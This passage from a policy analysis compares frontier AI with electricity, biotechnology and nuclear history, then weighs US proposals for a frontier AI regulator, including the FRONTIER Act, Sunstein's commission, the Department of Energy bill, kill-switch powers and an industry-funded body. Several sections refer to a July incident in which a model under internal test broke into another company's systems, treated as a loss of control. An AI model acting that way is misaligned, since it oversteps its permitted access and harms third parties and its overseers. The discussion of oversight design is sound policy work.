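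MacCarthy (2023) writes in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* that American agencies can usually regulate AI vendors only indirectly, and only when the vendors' systems are designed for an activity the agency already oversees. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. This puts pressure on the companies that sell such tools, but much less on the developer of a general chatbot that a manager uses to rank applicants.

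But a model's flexibility also makes it harder to hold its developer responsible. Wang and colleagues note that courts seldom make companies pay for harm they couldn't foresee, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes planned by phone. Under a similar rule in American product law, the maker of a component such as a motor is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial part in building it into the product that caused the harm. That rule depends on telling the component from the product, and once a customer has adapted a model, a court may struggle to determine which company's work caused the failure.

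But Ng's comparison understates how much control developers have. Many run their models on their own computers and let customers connect over the internet. They can refuse a request, detect an account sending thousands of suspicious ones, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A motor maker can do none of this once the motor has left the factory. A developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, but it can make misuse harder. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of that control and is in much the same position as the motor maker.

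### Decades against months

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Its writer thinks their policy conclusions may still be correct, but for different reasons.

The objection is a good one, since electricity spread slowly and safety rules had time to develop alongside it. The first National Electrical Code appeared 15 years after Edison's first central station opened. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with hazards that arise through use, such as a bad sepsis predictor, but no extra time to deal with a model that can break into other companies' computers before its developer has sold it to anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, including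 cybersecurity, because its abilities develop unevenly.

Rapid improvement isn't new, though, as the officials who set export limits on computers found in the 1990s. Both cases support rules that can be revised quickly, but they don't settle whether one agency or several should be in charge, since a single agency with a slow procedure would fall behind too.

### The same five questions

The table compares frontier AI with electricity, computing and biotechnology, using the questions from the earlier table on single agencies. The last two questions differ slightly because the three older technologies never had a single agency.

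| | Electricity | Computing | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties would need a licence? | Few suppliers, but millions of users | Few makers of large machines in the 1960s, later anyone who writes software | A limited number of laboratories in 1977, later many firms and farms | Few frontier developers, but many firms that build on their models |
| Is there a physical choke point? | Yes, power stations and lines | Only for the fastest machines, and clusters weakened it | Weak, because microbes multiply | Yes for training, which needs advanced chips, but weak once weights are public |
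| Does one harm dominate? | Blackouts on the grid, but not among the uses | No | Escape from laboratories at first, then many | No; hacking, help with weapons and loss of control all matter, as do many harms from uses |
| Which layer has its own regulator? | The core, for prices and reliability | None, apart from export controls on machines | None, though NIH set rules for research | The core in the EU; in the US, only under state laws |
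| How has the arrangement lasted? | State commissions since 1907; mandatory grid standards since 2007 | Sector regulators took on software; Sweden cut back its file licences | NIH relaxed its rules in 1978; the 1986 division survives | Too early to tell; the EU's main powers began in August 2026 |

Frontier AI is most like electricity in having a few suppliers and a huge number of users. Ng and Williamson both chose electrical examples, but electricity has bodies dedicated to supply as well as separate regulators for appliances and medical devices. Their comparison therefore supports having sector regulators oversee the uses of AI, but it doesn't support leaving the core technology unregulated.

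Frontier AI resembles electricity less after a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then download the model, which they can't do with a power station. A published model is more like free software such as Log4j, which anyone can copy and no agency oversees, or like a microbe that someone can grow from a single vial.

Frontier AI most resembles biotechnology in that its hazards can arise during research. The 1986 division of biotechnology oversight rested on the assumption that the danger came from the product and its use. The July break-in is a counterexample to that assumption for AI.

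Of the comparisons with earlier technologies, the variety of harms is the least encouraging for a single agency. The radio and steamboat regulators did comparatively well, but each began with one dominant harm. An agency for frontier models would have to understand both hacking and pathogens, though it would face far fewer harms than an agency responsible for every use of AI.

### What an analogy can establish

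People can usually find a technology that supports the conclusion they want about AI. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed the comparisons people make with AI, which include fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. Even a single technology can support different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but didn't race in the same way to build power stations, because an accident would mostly harm people nearby.

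Calls for new institutions to govern AI are also weak evidence of how closely it resembles earlier technologies. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* traces such calls back to the International Telegraph Union of 1865 and finds that major inventions have prompted them ever since.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends analogies between AI and nuclear technology against the objection that the two differ too much. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many used that history to describe a problem more precisely, to warn about policies that had failed, or to get people to consider ambitious proposals. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble a reactor or a bomb, and finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for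 example, compares the catastrophic risks of AI and nuclear technology but notes that AI models spread far more easily than nuclear materials.

Hatz is persuasive about how people can use analogies, but an analogy can make a proposal respectable without showing that it would work. A past case can show that an arrangement is possible and suggest why it succeeded, but someone still has to check whether the same reason applies to AI. Sector regulators did well with motors because a motor's dangers depend mostly on the machine around it, so it matters whether a model's dangers also depend mostly on the system around it.

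Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already proposing the rules for these technologies as models for AI. It compares the resources needed to develop each one, how serious its risks were, how far people agreed about those risks, and whether it involved physical things that officials could control. None was a perfect match for AI.

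His advice therefore depends on how AI develops. AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment may suit international controls like those on nuclear technology. AI with minimal risks may suit the light approach taken to the internet. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain may suit something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. He is wary of copying the rules for encryption.

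These categories are helpful, but a single model can move between them. Training a dangerous model requires chips that inspectors can find. Once its weights are public, people can copy it as a file, and Vermeer found that things without a physical form are far harder to govern. The model may therefore resemble nuclear technology more closely until the developer publishes the weights, and genetic engineering afterwards.

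## Where should authority over frontier AI sit?

By early December 2026 the US Congress had not decided who should oversee frontier AI. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

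The proposals differ mainly in where they put authority. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to rely on existing sector regulators. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants a new commission. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create a small Commerce Department office for frontier developers, while a 2025 Senate bill would give authority to the Department of Energy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body.

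| | Sector regulators only | New commission | Small office for frontier developers | Energy department | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer governed | Applications | Core, perhaps applications too | Core | Core | Core |
| Main powers | Those in existing laws | Rules, fines, emergency orders, perhaps licences | Rules, audits, fines, emergency orders | Compulsory testing | Testing, voluntary at first |
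| Expertise | Each field of use | New staff | New staff and private verifiers | Computing and weapons | Staff hired with industry money |
| Who can remove its head | Usually the president | Probably the president | The commerce secretary | The president | Its board, under a federal supervisor |
| Most likely costly error | Missing a danger that arises before any use | One bad decision affects every developer | Failing to check the verifiers | Hiding its own failures | Testing too leniently |
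| Closest precedent | Biotechnology framework of 1986 | DNA commission proposed in 1977 | Steamboat inspection | Atomic Energy Commission | Grid reliability council before 2007 |

### What the Supreme Court changed

Many American regulators have been independent agencies, whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Interstate Commerce Commission was the first modern one, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

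On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to dismiss anyone else who uses it. The Court counted writing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies in federal court as uses of executive power.

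An AI regulator without any of those powers could do little more than advise. If Congress grants them, the president can probably dismiss the regulator's heads at will. The Supreme Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from at-will dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

Congress can still limit a president's influence by requiring the Senate to confirm appointees, or by requiring a quorum or a large majority before an agency acts. Suppose a five-member commission can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to issue a rule. The president's party needs at least one vote from the other party. But if the president dismisses the other party's members, the commission can't issue rules. These requirements make it harder to misuse a regulator, but they can't force it to act, and failing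 to act may be the greater danger with frontier AI.

The ruling also makes some of the history a less useful guide. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the FCC and FERC did most of their work while people assumed that presidents could not freely dismiss their members. Data protection authorities in Europe still have that safeguard, since EU law requires them to be independent of their governments.

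### Existing regulators and nothing new

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) advises Congress not to create any new federal rule-making body for AI. It recommends relying on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. It also asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers.

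The officials who divided biotechnology among agencies in 1986 reasoned in much the same way, and the early record supports them. The FDA approved engineered insulin quickly because it already knew what safe insulin was. A medical regulator reviewing an AI system that reads scans has a similar advantage.

Oxitec's mosquito went to the wrong agency first, which counts against this option. A more serious objection is that companies pay for most frontier AI research themselves, so no government funder can set conditions on it the way the agencies that paid for most biotechnology research could in 1986.

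The White House also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "inherently interstate". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the Attleboro case, which left interstate wholesale electricity without a regulator for eight years. The framework would deliberately create the same kind of gap by removing the states' authority over developers without giving it to a federal regulator.

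Defenders of the framework could cite telephone regulation. In 1980 the FCC displaced state regulation of customers' equipment without replacing it, and competition kept prices down. But competition does much less to prevent harm to third parties, such as a break-in at another company.

They can also point out that prosecutors, courts and the FTC already deal with companies that harm strangers. But these bodies usually act after the damage is done, and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer may not have to report it to them.

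The White House has since moved away from the position in its March framework, which it published before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. By June it was using export law against that model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach won't work.

### A commission or a cabinet department

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would generally weigh costs and benefits when writing rules, and it might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein describes the paper as tentative notes and leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies or collect its funding from them.

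He sees a good argument for making the commission independent but thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to do so. Instead, he suggests the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and the presidents it would most need to restrain are the most likely to break it.

Sunstein's notes leave open whether the commission would govern only developers or every company that uses AI. If it covered only developers, it would be a larger version of the small office in the FRONTIER Act. If it covered every use, Congress would have to take powers from medical, banking and vehicle regulators, and the committees allied with those regulators would resist.

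Congress has moved powers like this before, usually after a crisis. One of Sunstein's examples, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took over consumer protection work from several banking regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau also shows how vulnerable a single agency can be. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, although Congress had not repealed the law that created it.

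The commission senators proposed for recombinant DNA in 1977 is probably the closest precedent for a frontier AI commission, because it too would have dealt with hazards that arise in research. It also gives one reason against creating a new commission, since scientists became much less worried within about two years and the country would have had a licensing agency for a danger most experts no longer feared.

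Defenders of an AI commission can reasonably answer that it could loosen its own rules without waiting for Congress, as NIH did with its guidelines. The Atomic Energy Commission shows the danger of a different mistake, having one body both promote and police an industry, but Sunstein's list doesn't include promotion.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, according to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Presidents could always dismiss cabinet secretaries, so the Slaughter ruling makes little difference to this idea. Developers can now carry on while Congress argues, but under a pause, delay would hurt them, so they would want Congress to finish quickly.

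Biologists voluntarily paused their riskiest DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference, and hardly any of them had a product to sell. Congress took more than 14 months after the September 2001 attacks to pass the law creating the Department of Homeland Security. If American AI companies had to pause for that long while Congress created an AI department, developers abroad could overtake them, since the best Chinese open models were already only a few months behind.

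### A small office for frontier developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules for frontier developers, while the FDA, the banking regulators and others would keep their authority over uses of AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It followed a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act.

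Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers, with each higher tier also carrying the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual independent audit |
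| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Keep a licensed verifier that assesses the company's safety work continuously |

The attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, a year of maximum daily fines for one violation would total $365 million, or 7.3 per cent of revenue. A single $1 million fine under New York's law would be 0.02 per cent.

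The tiers are a sensible way to spare small companies, but the under secretary could only raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by rule, not lower it. Because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models will probably fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own verifier, and the two might want to keep each other happy. Similarly, steamboat captains in 1838 could choose inspectors for their leniency.

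The bill's defenders can reply that the under secretary would license the verifiers, write rules on their conflicts of interest, and revoke licences. The GAO would report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. This is more protection than Congress provided in 1838, but it depends on whether the under secretary's office can check the verifiers' work.

The bill does very little to build that office. It creates the post in a single line of its definitions and lets the commerce secretary fill it without a Senate vote. It authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. The June draft would have relied on CAISI, the existing testing centre, and given it $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical staff. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI.

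The office would also have only 180 days to write three sets of rules. Even NERC, which already had its own policies, needed almost two years to produce enforceable standards, and the EPA spent 11 years on its regulations for engineered microbes. A new office would probably miss its deadline by a wide margin.

In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published a separate text that would give the testing centre its own legal basis by establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If both texts became law as they stand, one part of the Commerce Department would have the testing experts and another would write the rules.

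It may also be simpler for government staff to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about an OpenAI plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so CAISI's capacity would limit how effective the requirement could be. With about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

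Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* takes a middle position, in which government would do the assessments first and gradually hand them over if a healthy private market developed. This order seems safer, since few private assessors exist yet to license.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order requiring a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings and would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

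These limits reduce the harm a mistaken order can do. Anthropic had no published standard to meet when export controls led it to disable two models in June. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. They might still use export law by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

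The bill would also cover more of what happened in July than the state laws do. Its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The damage was too small to justify an emergency order unless officials had expected much worse to follow.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft went further and would have banned state laws about AI development for three years. In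 *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

After the Slaughter ruling, state offices are the only American regulators of frontier developers whose heads the president cannot dismiss. The sponsors may not have intended to give up this advantage. If a president left the federal office empty, New York's office could still question developers, unless Congress had already taken away its authority. Martin Landau's argument for redundancy fits this case better than most, because the state and federal offices would check the same developers but answer to different politicians.

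Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. States could still adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not name the agency that would hold the emergency powers. The sponsors released a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

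Car emissions are a good precedent for a federal floor that states can exceed, because California's stricter limits helped push two federal agencies into their joint rule of 2009. But car makers reasonably did not want to build different cars for different states. This problem is smaller for AI developers because they could send the same incident report to several offices, but it would grow if states began to require different safety tests.

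Groups that want stronger federal rules tend to want state laws to survive too. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked for mandatory government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and no removal of strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, according to Gadinis. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets developers release models without approval unless the secretary issues an emergency order.

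### A security or energy department

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test the most capable AI models. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress and study options for superintelligent AI, including nationalising it.

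The Department of Energy is a more natural choice than its name suggests. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, which have very fast computers, weapons experts, and long experience keeping secrets. Testing whether a model can help someone make a bomb requires all three. Hassabis's plan would also use the national laboratories for national security testing.

The Atomic Energy Commission, an ancestor of the Department of Energy, is the closest precedent. It kept control of a dangerous technology while users were few and a key input was scarce, but it also hid worrying safety test results while promoting new reactors.

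The Department of Energy has a similar conflict of interest over AI. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department works with leading developers on the programme, and officials who need a company's model for their own projects may be reluctant to report that it is unsafe.

Defenders can answer that this bill asks the department to test models and report to Congress, not to run the industry. They can also argue that some findings have to stay secret, because describing how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. Both answers are good, but they support having the department run the dangerous tests while another body decides what to do with the results.

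The AI Kill Switch Act would require the most advanced developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

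This overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, which gives the same kind of emergency power to the commerce secretary alone. If both passed unchanged, the two departments might each claim the authority to decide in an emergency where hours could matter. Congress would have to choose one of them beforehand.

### A body the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an AI standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding.

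The body would use a changing set of tests, rather than the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models count as frontier models. Efficient developers could stay under a fixed computing threshold. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed.

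Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Neither the September accord nor Trump's new task force created the watchdog.

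Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the government, but reports conflict on whom the new body would answer to. The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal said in July that it would report to the SEC, while Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. Bloomberg noted that the plan could still change, so both accounts may have been right when they appeared.

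The difference matters even though the president can probably dismiss both supervisors. The SEC decides by a vote of several commissioners, usually after publishing a proposal, while a single official can change policy in an afternoon. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation but has no particular knowledge of hacking or pathogens. It is also mainly interested in what AI companies tell investors, as with Anthropic since its shares went on sale in November.

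The best precedents for a private body are those that fire insurers created for electricity, because the insurers had their own money at stake. Under the Treasury plan, Wall Street firms would help AI companies set the safety standards, and banks have a lot to lose from AI-assisted hacking. Their involvement may be the plan's strongest feature, though banks have much less reason to worry about pathogens.

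The electric grid is a less encouraging precedent, because NERC's voluntary policies weakened once the utilities became rivals, as frontier developers already are. Hassabis envisions voluntary review as a short first stage, but making it compulsory would require a law, and the companies that volunteered might lobby against it.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. An industry body for frontier AI would have about five members, and each would provide a large share of the budget and know the others' engineers personally. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities set up their own inspection body, which worked fairly well because each utility feared that an accident at another company's plant could close its own. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed that body and could shut a plant down.

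In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but say it leaves several questions unanswered. They compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies collected before the 2008 crisis from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

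A body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. Allies may not accept an American industry body as the source of international standards. The tests are also immature, since models quickly outgrow them and can change after passing.

The main recommendation is to separate three jobs. Funding for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested" should come only from outside the industry. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and a third arrangement would cover the evaluations. This protects better than a balanced board because the people who set the standards would not depend on the companies that have to meet them.

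Gadinis would go further and keep the standard-setters outside government as well. He argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks and review committees but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it. His model is accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, a foundation took over the board, whose members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. From 2009 a group of securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but not its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

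That example shows that independence can last without a president's permission. But companies follow accounting standards because a public authority requires it, and investors can sometimes check the reported results later against the cash. Auditors missed the fraud at Enron while earning large fees from the company, and in 2002 Congress put audit firms under a new board supervised by the SEC. An AI auditor would face the same temptation to go easy on a paying client, and a missed fault could harm people who had never dealt with the developer.

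A private body with real power would also need public supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A body that could keep a model off the American market would very likely need a similar review. A federal official would then have the last word, and the president could probably dismiss that official.

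### Two failures under each option

The table shows who would handle a break-in like July's and a faulty update to a hospital's scan reader if Congress adopted the proposals as their sponsors describe them.

| Option | A model in an internal test breaks into another company | An update makes a scan reader miss collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators only | Police, the FTC and attorneys general, afterwards | FDA |
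| Sunstein's commission | The commission could investigate and issue emergency orders | FDA, unless Congress moves its powers |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer would probably have to report it, and the commerce secretary could stop the model if the risk were catastrophic | FDA |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy, if it was already testing that model | FDA |
| Hassabis's body | No clear role, because its reviews start shortly before release | FDA |

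The FDA would regulate the scan reader under almost every option, so the debate over a new AI regulator is mostly about who should oversee developers. Even Sunstein's commission would replace the sector regulators only if Congress gave it their powers.

None of these proposals would do much to help the FDA find out that the shared model has changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Sunstein suggests his commission consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget office, but he doesn't mention any sector regulator. Congress could require whoever oversees developers to pass such reports to the agencies responsible for the affected products, much as FERC must ask fish and wildlife agencies for advice before it licenses a dam.
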